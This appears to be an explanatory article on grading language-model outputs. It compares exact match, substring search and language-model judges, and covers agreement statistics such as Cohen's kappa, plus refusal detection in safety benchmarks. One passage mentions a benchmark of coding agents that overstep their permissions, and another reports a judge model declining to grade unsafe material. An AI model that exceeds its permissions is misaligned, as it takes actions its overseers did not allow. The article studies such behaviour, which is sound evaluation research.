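# String matching and language-model judges as graders of model outputs, and how reworded prompts affect their agreement

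## How do string matching and language-model judges grade an answer?

Researchers evaluate language models largely by asking them questions and counting the correct answers. There are usually too many answers for people to grade. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, 227 of the questions alone produced 95,072 outputs. Researchers therefore use a grader, which is any automatic procedure that turns a model's output into a score or a label. Most graders are one of two kinds. String matching applies a fixed rule to the output's text, such as checking whether it contains an expected word. A judge is a language model that receives the output of another model (the tested model) with grading instructions and returns a verdict.

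String matching and language-model judges both usually grade an answer against a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers stored with the question as correct. String matching compares the characters of the two answers, while a judge is supposed to compare their meanings. The two methods can therefore disagree about a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, and rewording the question can be enough to make a model give such an answer.

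### One question, five answers

In this example, the question is "Which gas do plants take in from the air for photosynthesis?" and the reference answer is "carbon dioxide". Exact match requires the whole output to equal the reference answer, while substring search requires only that the output contain it. A regular expression is a pattern that a program searches for in a text. The one here extracts whatever follows "Answer:" on the last line, and the grader compares that with the reference answer. The regular-expression column assumes that the task prompt (the prompt that the tested model receives) asked for such a line, and that every output except the refusal ends with one.

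| Output | Exact match | Substring search | Regular expression | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide. | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Plants take in carbon dioxide through their leaves. | incorrect | correct | correct | correct |
| CO2 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| Oxygen, not carbon dioxide. | incorrect | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| I don't know. | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | not attempted |

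The judge column holds the labels that sensible instructions call for. A real judge can miss them.

Substring search and the judge each pass three of the five outputs, so both give a score of 60%, but they disagree about two of the outputs. Substring search rejects the correct answer "CO2" and accepts the incorrect answer about oxygen, and these two errors cancel in the total. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that two graders agree, and measuring agreement requires comparing their grades on each output.

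The regular expression handles the oxygen answer well because the closing line would read "Answer: oxygen". But if the tested model had left that line out, the program would have found nothing to compare and rejected all five outputs, including the first. The model would have failed at format compliance, which means producing output in the form the prompt asks for, whether or not the content is right.

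### Normalisation and extraction

The exact-match column assumes that both texts have first been normalised, which removes differences such as capital letters and punctuation. Without this step, a program comparing the raw characters would treat "Carbon dioxide." and "carbon dioxide" as different and reject a correct answer. *SQuAD* (2016), an early reading-comprehension benchmark, ignored punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The method has hardly changed since. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lowercases the text, strips punctuation and articles, and collapses runs of spaces.

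None of these steps turns "CO2" into "carbon dioxide", and human answers can also fail to match. When *SQuAD* graded one person's answers against other people's, only 77.0% matched exactly. Most of the mismatches came from optional words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

Many papers now use the name "exact match" for a looser rule. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports "exact match" but also accepts an output that contains the reference answer. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) do the same in *Replacing Judges with Juries* when they compare string matching with judges, because they consider containment better suited to long outputs. *Not One Belief* (2026) accepts whole-word containment in either direction, so "dioxide" alone would pass as an answer to the question about plants. All such rules credit an answer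 that mentions the reference only to reject it, a weakness the same paper illustrates with "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper". A reader who sees "exact match" in a results table therefore needs to check which rule was used.

Extraction, the other preparatory step, cuts the output down to the part that holds the answer, but a careless cut can remove a correct answer. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* keeps the text up to the first line break or the first full stop that looks like the end of a sentence. If an output began "Plants need several things. Carbon dioxide comes from the air", this rule would keep only the first sentence and lose the answer in the second.

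Even simple answers can be hard to find. All 227 of the *KCSAT-ML* questions mentioned above have a whole number as their answer, and the extraction rules still recovered a final answer from only 74.1% of the outputs. *PoTRE* (2026) lists the kinds of right answer that strict matching rejected in its sample:

- conversational padding, as in "The answer is A" or "Option I" where the reference was a single letter
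- the full text of a multiple-choice option in place of its letter
- another notation for the same number, such as 7/5 for 1.4
- a more specific answer, such as "Aspergillosis" where the reference was "Fungal infection"

Better extraction handles the padding, and programs that test whether two expressions are mathematically equal can handle the fractions. The last case requires knowing that aspergillosis is a fungal infection, which a program can't determine by comparing characters.

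Designers of string-matching graders must choose how to score an output in which the program finds no answer. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* documents the graders in Inspect, the evaluation toolkit of Britain's AI Security Institute. Inspect marks an output without the required pattern as incorrect and logs an invalid format as the reason. A right answer in the wrong format therefore gets the same score as a wrong answer, but a researcher can later use the log to tell them apart. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge behind early reading lessons, tries six regular expressions on answers to multiple-choice questions and sends only the outputs that match none of them to a language-model judge. It also records which method produced each label.

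String matching takes little compute, always gives the same label to the same text, and uses a rule anyone can read. Raschka, who writes about building language models, recommends it wherever the answer has one canonical form, provided the evaluator settles the normalisation in advance and does not adjust it after seeing the model's mistakes. Otherwise the evaluator gradually changes the rule to fit whatever the tested model writes.

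### What happens in a judge call

In a judge call, a program fills in a template of instructions, called the judge prompt, with the question, the tested model's output and, usually, the reference answer, and sends it to the judge. The judge replies, often with some reasoning before its verdict, and a second program uses string matching to find the verdict in the reply. In the default setup that UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes, the judge is told to reason first and then finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. A regular expression takes the last such grade in the reply, because the judge may have quoted an earlier one from the tested model's output.

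That last step can also fail. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, had two judges label 21,600 replies to requests for help with research, many of which involved misconduct. GPT-5.5 returned a usable verdict for 99.5% of the replies and Claude Opus 4.7 for 95.5%. Evaluators differ in how they handle answers without a usable verdict. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* leaves them unscored and excludes them from the average, on the grounds that the measuring instrument failed, not the tested model. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* marks them incorrect. With 4.5% of verdicts missing, this choice can move a score by up to 4.5 percentage points. Excluding them can also skew the score if the judge fails more often on some kinds of replies than others. Claude Opus 4.7 failed on about 3% of replies to openly improper requests and 7% of replies to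 the requests that disguised the misconduct most.

The judge prompt defines what counts as correct, so two evaluations can report the same grades but apply different standards. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with a single short answer each. Their judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The prompt includes examples of each grade and rules for awkward cases: typing errors in a name do not matter, a hedged answer is acceptable if it contains the reference answer and nothing false, and where the reference is "120k", "115k" passes and "113k" does not. *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three SimpleQA grades, but its prompt is a few lines long and has no examples. It lists "incomplete" answers under incorrect, whereas Wei and colleagues define an answer that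 gives only part of the reference, without contradicting it, as not attempted, although their own prompt labels the bare answer "Malia" incorrect when the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's two daughters.

Some judges work without a reference answer, so they must know or work out the answer themselves. In *VerifyBench* (2025), the judge prompt for this setting supplies a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, and asks for a final "Yes" or "No". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that such judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. A reference answer helps with that, but any gaps in it carry over to the judge's grading. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* found gaps in its lists of accepted answers only because many models kept giving the same valid synonym.

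A judge may not use the reference answer it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told the judges to grade by them. The judges became much less reliable because they relied on what they had learned in training instead. This may lead a judge to accept a right answer when the benchmark's reference is mistaken, but it leaves the researcher unsure whether a score is based on the reference or on the judge's training.

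Some questions have no correct answer to put in the reference field. In a test of whether a model flatters its users, for example, the judge prompt instead describes the behaviour to look for.

All of these judges score one output at a time. Evaluators can also show a judge two outputs and ask which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) published prompts for both methods, including one that supplies a reference answer and asks for a rating from 1 to 10. Verga and colleagues write the options as J(a), J(a, r) and J(a, b), where J is the judge, a and b are outputs, and r is the reference. A pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either output is right, and it can depend on which output comes first, so evaluators commonly run both orders. String matching has no pairwise equivalent, so comparisons between string matching and judges almost exclusively concern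 J(a, r).

### Measuring a grader's errors

Researchers test a grader by comparing its grades with people's labels on a sample of the same outputs. If people accept 80 answers out of 100, and a matcher accepts 60 of those 80 and no others, the matcher's grades differ from people's on 20 answers.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher: correct | 60 | 0 | 60 |
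| Matcher: incorrect | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

This matcher marks 20 correct outputs wrong (false negatives) and no wrong outputs correct (false positives). Precision, the share of outputs marked correct that really are correct, is 60/60 = 1.00. Recall, the share of correct outputs that are marked correct, is 60/80 = 0.75. Percent agreement, the share of all outputs on which the two labels match, is (60 + 20)/100 = 80%.

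Some of that agreement would arise by luck. If the matcher and the people handed out their labels at random but in the same proportions, both would say "correct" on 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of outputs and both would say "incorrect" on 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%, for an expected agreement of 56%. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters get beyond this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55

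A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to several raters.

None of these figures alone describes the matcher. Its precision is perfect, but it would give a score of 60% to a model that people would give 80%. Language-model judges can also score a model too low. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, compared how a judge and people labeled GPT-4o's answers. Both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The judge rejected 10.8% that people accepted, and accepted 0.9% that people rejected. This gives the judge a precision of 0.99, a recall of 0.85 and a kappa of about 0.74, and its score for GPT-4o is ten points lower than the people's. Many of the answers it rejected were consistent with the reference but less specific.

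The share of a judge's rejections that are mistakes also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the sample. When nearly every answer is correct, a few false negatives can make up a large part of the rejections. Wei and colleagues had a person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and their judge rejected 56 of the answers. They read those 56 and found that 15 were correct. If the other 944 were also correct, the judge's recall was above 0.98, but more than a quarter of its rejections were mistakes.

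### Why kappa can collapse

Kappa is hardest to interpret when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose people accept 95 of 100 outputs and a grader accepts all 100. They agree on 95% of the outputs, but expected agreement is also 95%, because a grader that accepts everything agrees with people whenever they accept an output. Kappa's numerator is observed agreement minus expected agreement, so kappa is zero. That score is fair because the grader doesn't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

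Graders that do look at the outputs can also have a kappa close to zero. If two graders each flag two of 100 outputs as wrong but pick different ones, they agree on 96 outputs. Expected agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is about −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, reports that real judges' kappa against people was near zero or negative for the kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. In *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026), a corpus built on professional codes of ethics, one label on a quality scale received 98.2% of the ratings. Kappa on that scale was 0.000, though even the pair of people who agreed least gave the same label 94.9% of the time.

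Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show how the balance of passes and fails affects kappa. Two examiners who assessed 60 dogs agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes, or 88%, but 52 of those 53 were passes, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data into 27 shared passes and 26 shared fails, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

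The examiners agreed on only one fail and disagreed on seven eyes, so the data gave little reason to trust them on fails. The low kappa reflects this problem, which percent agreement hides. But kappa alone can't show whether the graders are poor or the sample has too few fails to test them. Agreement calculated separately for each label, 94% for passes and 22% for fails, is more informative than either summary, and the full table is better still. Some researchers also report a coefficient that is less sensitive to skew, such as Gwet's AC1, which Anichkov and colleagues report beside kappa.

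Kappas from samples with different label mixes are not directly comparable, but leaving kappa out is worse. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with known preferences, and found that percent agreement exceeded kappa by 38.6 points on average. The best judge had a percent agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. (The paper calls percent agreement "exact match", but it doesn't involve string matching.) The paper attributes the gap to balanced labels, but unbalanced labels seem a more likely cause. The best judge's figures imply that about 0.69 agreement was expected by chance, whereas two equally common labels would give 0.50.

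### Four things that "agreement" can mean

Papers on graders use the word "agreement" for four different comparisons.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| A grader with people | the outputs | who or what labels them |
| String matching with a judge | the outputs | the grader |
| A tested model's answers with one another | the tested model and the meaning of the question | the wording of the task prompt |
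| A judge's verdicts with one another | the judge and the outputs | the wording of the judge prompt |

Agreement with people is the only direct evidence that a grader is right, and it is limited because people disagree among themselves. Meguimtsop and colleagues report that three people agreed with one another on 90.5% to 93.2% of a sample of about 1,000 replies, while two language-model judges matched the people's majority label on 90.8% and 91.5%. By that measure, the judges did about as well as another person would. Across the whole benchmark, the judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of replies, more often than either agreed with people. The samples differ, but this suggests that the judges share some errors, in which case agreement from a second judge is weaker evidence that a grade is correct than it seems.

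Measuring agreement between string matching and a judge involves no human grading, so a disagreement doesn't show which grader was wrong. *KCSAT-ML* found that the two gave the same label 99.31% of the time on outputs from which its rules could extract an answer. This is reassuring for whole-number answers in a recognisable form, but it leaves out the quarter of outputs from which the rules extracted nothing. A judge is most useful on those outputs, but there is also the least to check it against. The judge accepted an answer that the rules rejected in 351 of the 483 disagreements. The paper reports no systematic tendency in this, but a ratio of nearly three to one looks uneven.

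Comparing a tested model's answers across task prompts requires paraphrases, which reword the original prompt but keep its meaning and every requirement. It also requires a grader, whose errors affect the result. Suppose a model answers "carbon dioxide" to one wording of the question about plants and "CO2" to another. The answers mean the same thing and people would accept both, but substring search would mark the first right and the second wrong.

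The corresponding experiment for a judge holds the outputs fixed and rewords the judge prompt. Verga and colleagues tried six versions of a prompt for GPT-4 as a judge, and its agreement with people, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.518 to 0.725. These values don't measure how many verdicts changed from one prompt to the next. Some of the versions also added examples or new instructions, so they were not paraphrases.

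Any count of changed verdicts or answers also needs a repeat baseline, which is how often a model or judge gives the same result when it receives the identical prompt twice. Without this baseline, a verdict that would have changed anyway looks like an effect of the wording. String matching always gives the same text the same label, but a judge may not, because many run with settings that make their replies partly random. Anichkov and colleagues ran their judge three times on the same 300 records and saw no verdict change, but that result covers one judge and one prompt, so each new setup needs its own check.

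## Which grader agrees better with people on short answers and refusals?

A good language-model judge agrees with people more often than string matching does, both on short factual answers and on whether a model has refused a request. The margin depends heavily on how the tested model phrases its answers, and some judges have done worse than a substring search. A grader that often disagrees with people about individual answers can still rank the tested models correctly, so an evaluator who only wants to compare models may not need the most accurate grader.

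### What exact match missed

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, regraded answers by hand to measure how much exact match understates models' accuracy. They put 301 questions from NQ-open, a benchmark of real information-seeking questions, to 12 systems. Ten searched Wikipedia and produced a short answer from the passages they found. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, which answered without searching. One was given only the question, and the other was also given 64 example questions with answers. Two of the researchers marked all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had produced them, and a third settled the 202 disagreements.

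Exact match scored all twelve systems too low compared with human grading. It scored the ten search-based systems 13 to 22 points lower. InstructGPT without examples scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human grading. With examples, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human grading, the highest human-graded score of the twelve. The examples probably raised the exact-match score because they showed the model how short an answer should be.

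Exact match rejected 493 answers that people accepted. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as the reference answer but used a fuller name, a synonym or a whole sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the reference was "1995". Another 20.6% answered questions with several right answers, not all of which the benchmark listed, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference. The remaining 14% or so came from ambiguous questions and mistaken references.

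The researchers then had InstructGPT and GPT-4 grade the 493 answers against the reference answers. InstructGPT rejected 149 and GPT-4 rejected 137. Both did little better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. This is partly because the people had judged whether each answer was true. They could use a search engine, and no answer was labeled as the reference, so a judge that follows a wrong reference will disagree with them.

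The judges also accepted answers that people had rejected, which exact match almost never does. People rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT wrote without examples, and 47 of those contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any source. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, while GPT-4 accepted nine. The answers were long and full of plausible detail, which InstructGPT, the weaker judge, counted in their favor.

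Kamalloo and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed rankings a tau of −1. Against the people's ranking, exact match had a tau of 0.23 and InstructGPT as a judge had 0.75. Exact match failed mainly on the two language models, both versions of InstructGPT, because it ranked both at the bottom while people ranked one of them at the top. For the ten search-based systems alone, the paper's scores give exact match a tau of about 0.65.

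More flexible references helped string matching agree with people. On 444 questions from an older competition, whose references were regular expressions that allowed for variant wordings, string matching ranked seven systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. Its scores were still 9.9 points too low on average.

### A judge that did worse than substring search

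Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, with 3,020 questions from the same source and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Five systems answered them: an older search-based system (DPR + FiD), three OpenAI models, and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The string-matching grader used exact match for the older system and substring search for the other four, whose answers were too long for exact match. The judge was GPT-3.5. The researchers labeled the answers themselves and, unlike Kamalloo and colleagues, followed the reference answer even when it contained a factual error.

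The table gives each grader's percent agreement with the human labels on the first set of questions.

| Answers from | String matching | GPT-3.5 as judge | A second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 89.7 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 95.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 96.6 |
| Bing Chat | 82.3 | 69.5 | 95.5 |

The judge beat string matching on only two of the five systems, and on Bing Chat it did far worse. Bing Chat's answers contained a lot of extra information, even after the researchers removed its citations and closing questions. The judge mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. It scored Bing Chat at 54.1%, the lowest of the five, while people scored it at 79.9%, the highest. Telling the judge to reason step by step raised its agreement with people on Bing Chat to 80.4%, still slightly below substring search.

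Long answers received undeserved credit in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, but here they lost credit they deserved. Extra text seems to make a weak judge less accurate without consistently making it too lenient or too strict. Length doesn't affect substring search as long as the reference appears somewhere in the answer. However, substring search can reject correct answers that are written differently, as it did with "September 8, 2010" when the reference was "8 September 2010".

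On TriviaQA, string matching scored all five systems between 7.4 and 8.1 points too low and ranked them exactly as people did. On the other set, the shortfall ranged from 9.7 to 17.0 points and string matching put one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. (Wang and colleagues write that no grader reproduced the human ranking, but their own TriviaQA scores contradict this. They also print two conflicting sets of human scores, and the figures here come from the set that fits their other results.)

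### Thirteen graders on the same answers

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, compared more graders than either earlier study. They collected answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. The nine models tested were GPT-4 Turbo and the base and chat versions of Llama-2 (in three sizes) and Mistral 7B. A base model is trained only to continue text, and a chat model is trained further to hold a conversation. Eleven of the graders are judges in the sense used here. The paper also counts exact match and substring search among its "thirteen judge models".

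The researchers chose this task because people rarely disagree about the labels. Three people labeled 1,200 of the answers, and on average each agreed with the majority label 98.5% of the time, so one person per answer was enough for the rest.

They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but calculates expected agreement from both raters' pooled labels. In the earlier example, people accepted 80 of 100 answers, a matcher accepted 60, and the two agreed on 80. The pooled acceptance rate is 70%, so expected agreement is 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58, and pi is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52. Kappa for the same data is 0.55. Pi is lower because it makes no allowance for one rater being stricter than the other, a difference that a test of graders should catch.

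People had a pi of 0.96 with their own majority. The best judges, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, reached 0.88, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.87, and substring search reached 0.64. Exact match was 26 points below people in percent agreement and about 0.64 below them in pi, but the pi gap is a rough figure because exact match's pi varied widely when the researchers resampled the questions. Three small models among the eleven judges did worse than substring search.

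This table shows where the disagreements fell, giving the percentage of each tested model's answers that people and three of the graders each accepted.

| Tested model | People | Llama-3 70B | Substring search | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.50 | 92.75 | 70.00 | 58.25 |
| Llama-2 70B base | 83.75 | 86.50 | 68.00 | 63.75 |
| Llama-2 13B base | 72.75 | 75.50 | 60.00 | 56.00 |
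| Llama-2 70B chat | 72.25 | 75.75 | 59.50 | 36.25 |
| Mistral 7B base | 71.75 | 73.50 | 57.25 | 59.50 |
| Llama-2 7B base | 62.50 | 64.25 | 50.75 | 46.75 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 60.75 | 62.50 | 44.00 | 20.25 |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 56.50 | 64.00 | 46.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 56.00 | 57.00 | 39.00 | 24.00 |

Exact match accepted a single answer out of 400 from Llama-2 13B chat, a model that people thought was right more than half the time. It was much harder on the chat models than on the base models, which had copied the short style of the five examples in the task prompt. The chat models had seen the same examples and an instruction to be concise. (One entry in the table must be wrong. Every exact match is also a substring match, so exact match cannot give Mistral 7B base the higher score.)

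### Why a harsh grader can still rank models correctly

Substring search scored every model 10 to 22 points too low, but it ranked the models in almost the same order as people did. Thakur and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The average correlation with people's rankings was 0.99 for substring search, 0.98 for the GPT-4 Turbo judge, 0.93 for the Llama-3 70B judge and 0.67 for exact match.

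A little algebra explains how this can happen. Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are correct, *r* the grader's recall, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. The score that the grader reports is then

score = r × a + f × (1 − a) = f + (r − f) × a

If *r* and *f* are the same for every tested model, and *r* is larger than *f*, the score rises whenever *a* rises, so the grader ranks the models correctly even if every score is wrong. However, the gaps between models are multiplied by (r − f), so a grader with a recall of 0.8 and no false positives turns a true gap of ten points into eight.

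A grader can rank models in the wrong order if it recognises a larger share of one model's correct answers than another's. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and the grader recognises 60% of its correct answers, while another is right 60% of the time and the grader recognises 90%. If the grader accepts no wrong answers, the first model scores 42% and the second 54%, so the less accurate model ranks higher.

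The scores fit this account. Substring search rarely accepts a wrong answer, so dividing its score for a model by the score people gave that model gives a rough estimate of its recall, the share of correct answers it accepts. This estimate ranges only from 0.70 to 0.82 across models, so substring search ranks all but one pair of models in the same order as people do. For exact match, the same calculation ranges from almost zero to 0.83, so it ranks GPT-4 Turbo third, behind two base models that people judged much weaker.

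Even substring search nearly ranked the wrong model first. People scored GPT-4 Turbo 7.75 points above Llama-2 70B base, but substring search gave it a lead of only two points, or eight answers in 400. A correct ranking with gaps this narrow could easily change with another sample of questions.

The difference between rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.93 also doesn't show that substring search ranks models better than Llama-3 70B does. Llama-3 70B ordered two pairs of the nine models differently from people, and people's scores separated one of those pairs by only two answers. The models also varied widely in ability, with scores from people ranging from 56% to 91.5%, which makes most of the ranking easy. Evaluators often need to compare models a point or two apart, and rank correlations from a group this varied are little evidence of whether a grader can do that.

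### The judges' own errors

Thakur and colleagues report that their three best judges gave scores within five points of those from human graders. Their full results include larger differences, such as Llama-3.1 70B giving Llama-2 13B chat 64.75%, 8.25 points above the human score.

Most of the judges were lenient. In a simple model used to estimate this, a judge reaches the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guesses. Llama-2 70B had an estimated 0.66 probability of reaching the right verdict, and when it guessed, it accepted the answer 99% of the time. Such a judge would accept about 34% of wrong answers (0.34 × 0.99). Llama-3 70B was right far more often, but it still accepted the answer in 90% of its guesses, and it scored all nine tested models higher than people did. GPT-4 Turbo was less inclined to accept answers and scored seven of the nine lower than people did.

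In an analysis of mistakes by type in 900 outputs from Llama-2 7B base, the judges GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B had the most difficulty recognizing incomplete answers as wrong. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6%. For answers that gave only part of what the question asked for, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" and "Mary" in place of "Edward VI" and "Mary I", the rates were 33.9% and 23.3%.

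Some of this apparent leniency may reflect a difference in instructions. The human graders' guidelines required them to mark underspecified answers incorrect, but the main judge prompt printed in the paper has no such rule and only asks whether the response is correct, given the references. Without instructions on how specific an answer must be, a judge will apply its own standard. The judge in *Beyond Case Law*, by contrast, was too strict about underspecified answers.

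Thakur and colleagues tested the judges on artificial answers. Some judges marked answers incorrect even when they were copied word for word from the references, and some accepted "Yes" and "Sure" as answers to trivia questions. Llama-2 70B did noticeably badly on these tests, even though its agreement with people on real answers was fairly high. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a judge given an irrelevant answer may mistakenly grade one of the references instead.

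String matching never rejects a verbatim reference answer, which is a reason to apply it first and a judge second, as *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* does. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, as a fallback for simple rules or semantic matching. This order saves money and prevents an erratic judge from rejecting plain correct answers. It doesn't correct the first step's false positives, so the first rule needs to be strict.

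Benchmark makers can avoid this problem by asking multiple-choice questions and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Thakur and colleagues object that this limits the abilities a benchmark can test and is increasingly unlike how people use language models. Free-text questions remove that limit but make the score depend on the grader.

The judges in these three studies are old, so their error rates probably overstate those of current models. In 2023, GPT-4 already accepted far fewer invented answers than InstructGPT. The rules for exact match and substring search have not changed, so the gap between them and the judges widens as judges improve. String matching's results still vary with the model being tested, because they depend on how closely its answers follow the expected form.

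### What counts as a refusal

Safety researchers often need to know whether a model refused a request. There is no reference answer to compare with, so string-matching graders search the output for typical refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This assumes that models use these phrases whenever they refuse and only then.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines refusal by whether the output gives useful help, regardless of how it opens. Under this definition, a phrase search can wrongly count an output as a refusal if it opens with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this" and then gives substantial help. It can also miss a refusal that opens with "Sure, here is my response" and then gives nothing useful.

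In a study by Xie and colleagues, six of the researchers labeled 7,040 responses to unsafe requests. Half of the responses were to plain requests, and half were to requests that the researchers had restyled, translated or encoded. On the 4,400 responses kept for testing, phrase search had a kappa of 0.37 with the human labels, and GPT-4o as a judge had 0.79. The altered requests probably made phrase search look worse. Some models repeated a translated request or replied to an encoded one with nonsense. The researchers count both as refusals, but phrase search can miss them because they need not contain an apology or the words "I cannot".

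After Xie and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,640 of their labeled responses, this much smaller judge did as well as GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.81. It graded the whole benchmark in about 11 seconds, while GPT-4o took about 260 seconds and phrase search took almost no time. The trained judge had an advantage because its training and test responses, though different, answered the same 440 requests and had the same human labelers.

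Judges can also fail on this task by refusing to give a verdict, which a phrase search can't do. When the researchers told Llama-3 8B to reason before giving its verdict, it reacted to the unsafe request in its prompt and declined to grade. The researchers counted each refusal as a disagreement, and the judge's kappa fell to −0.51.

### Refusals without the usual phrases

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, tested the same trained judge on 200 new responses from 32 models to biosecurity-related requests. Two people labeled each response as a refusal or not, agreeing on 90.5% and settling the rest by discussion. The phrase search used a published list of 31 phrases.

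| Grader | Refusals found (of 94) | Other responses flagged (of 106) | Implied refusal rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 0 | 47.0% | |
| Phrase search | 53 | 4 | 28.5% | 0.54 |
| Trained judge | 87 | 13 | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 2 | 43.0% | 0.88 |

Phrase search detected refusals with 93.0% precision but only 56.4% recall, missing 41 refusals. GPT-4o agreed with people best, with no special training for the task. The trained judge made 20 errors to GPT-4o's 12, but its overall refusal rate was slightly closer to the people's because its false refusals and missed refusals partly cancelled out. Quan and colleagues chose the trained judge for their benchmark because it runs on one graphics processor, whereas GPT-4o would have needed about 20,000 paid calls.

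Most of the 41 missed refusals were indirect. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit refusals, which contain a phrase that directly negates the requested action, from implicit ones, which leave the reader to infer that the model will not do it. For example, a model may express discomfort, or it may reinterpret the request as a harmless one and answer that without saying so.

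A judge can recognise these cases if its instructions describe them. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a prompt based on their human codebook, with 25 examples. The model's label of full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance matched the final human label on 95 of 100 responses, a kappa of 0.86. Its label of explicit or implicit matched the human label on 76 of the 77 responses that did not comply.

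Li and colleagues describe the refusals of the 16 models they studied as mostly explicit, and their agreement figures imply that only four or five of the 77 refusals were implicit. That is hard to reconcile with a phrase search missing 44% of refusals, unless the definitions or the models differ a good deal. A phrase search can also miss explicit refusals. It finds "I won't write that" only if "I won't" is on its list.

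### Why the results differ so much between samples

Phrase search did much better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026). The study collected responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs. Phrase search agreed with the human label on 90.0% of responses, and WildGuard, a language model trained to classify such responses, agreed on 96.3%.

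Both figures cover only the 401 responses on which all three human annotators agreed, so they leave out the hard cases. WildGuard matched the majority label on 89.5% of the full set. Many of the contested responses were neither clear refusals nor clear answers. When asked where to take a friend for dinner, one model replied with questions about the friend. WildGuard classified this as a refusal, and the annotators disagreed with one another.

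How far WildGuard beat phrase search also depended on which annotator decided what counted as a refusal. On the full set, WildGuard agreed with the first annotator 88.0% of the time, and phrase search did 87.6% of the time. With the second annotator, WildGuard agreed 94.9% of the time and phrase search 84.1%.

Across the three studies, the same kinds of grader have very different kappas.

| Responses labeled by | Phrase search | WildGuard | Trained Mistral 7B | GPT-4o |
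|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Quan and colleagues | 0.54 | | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Joad and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.93 | | |

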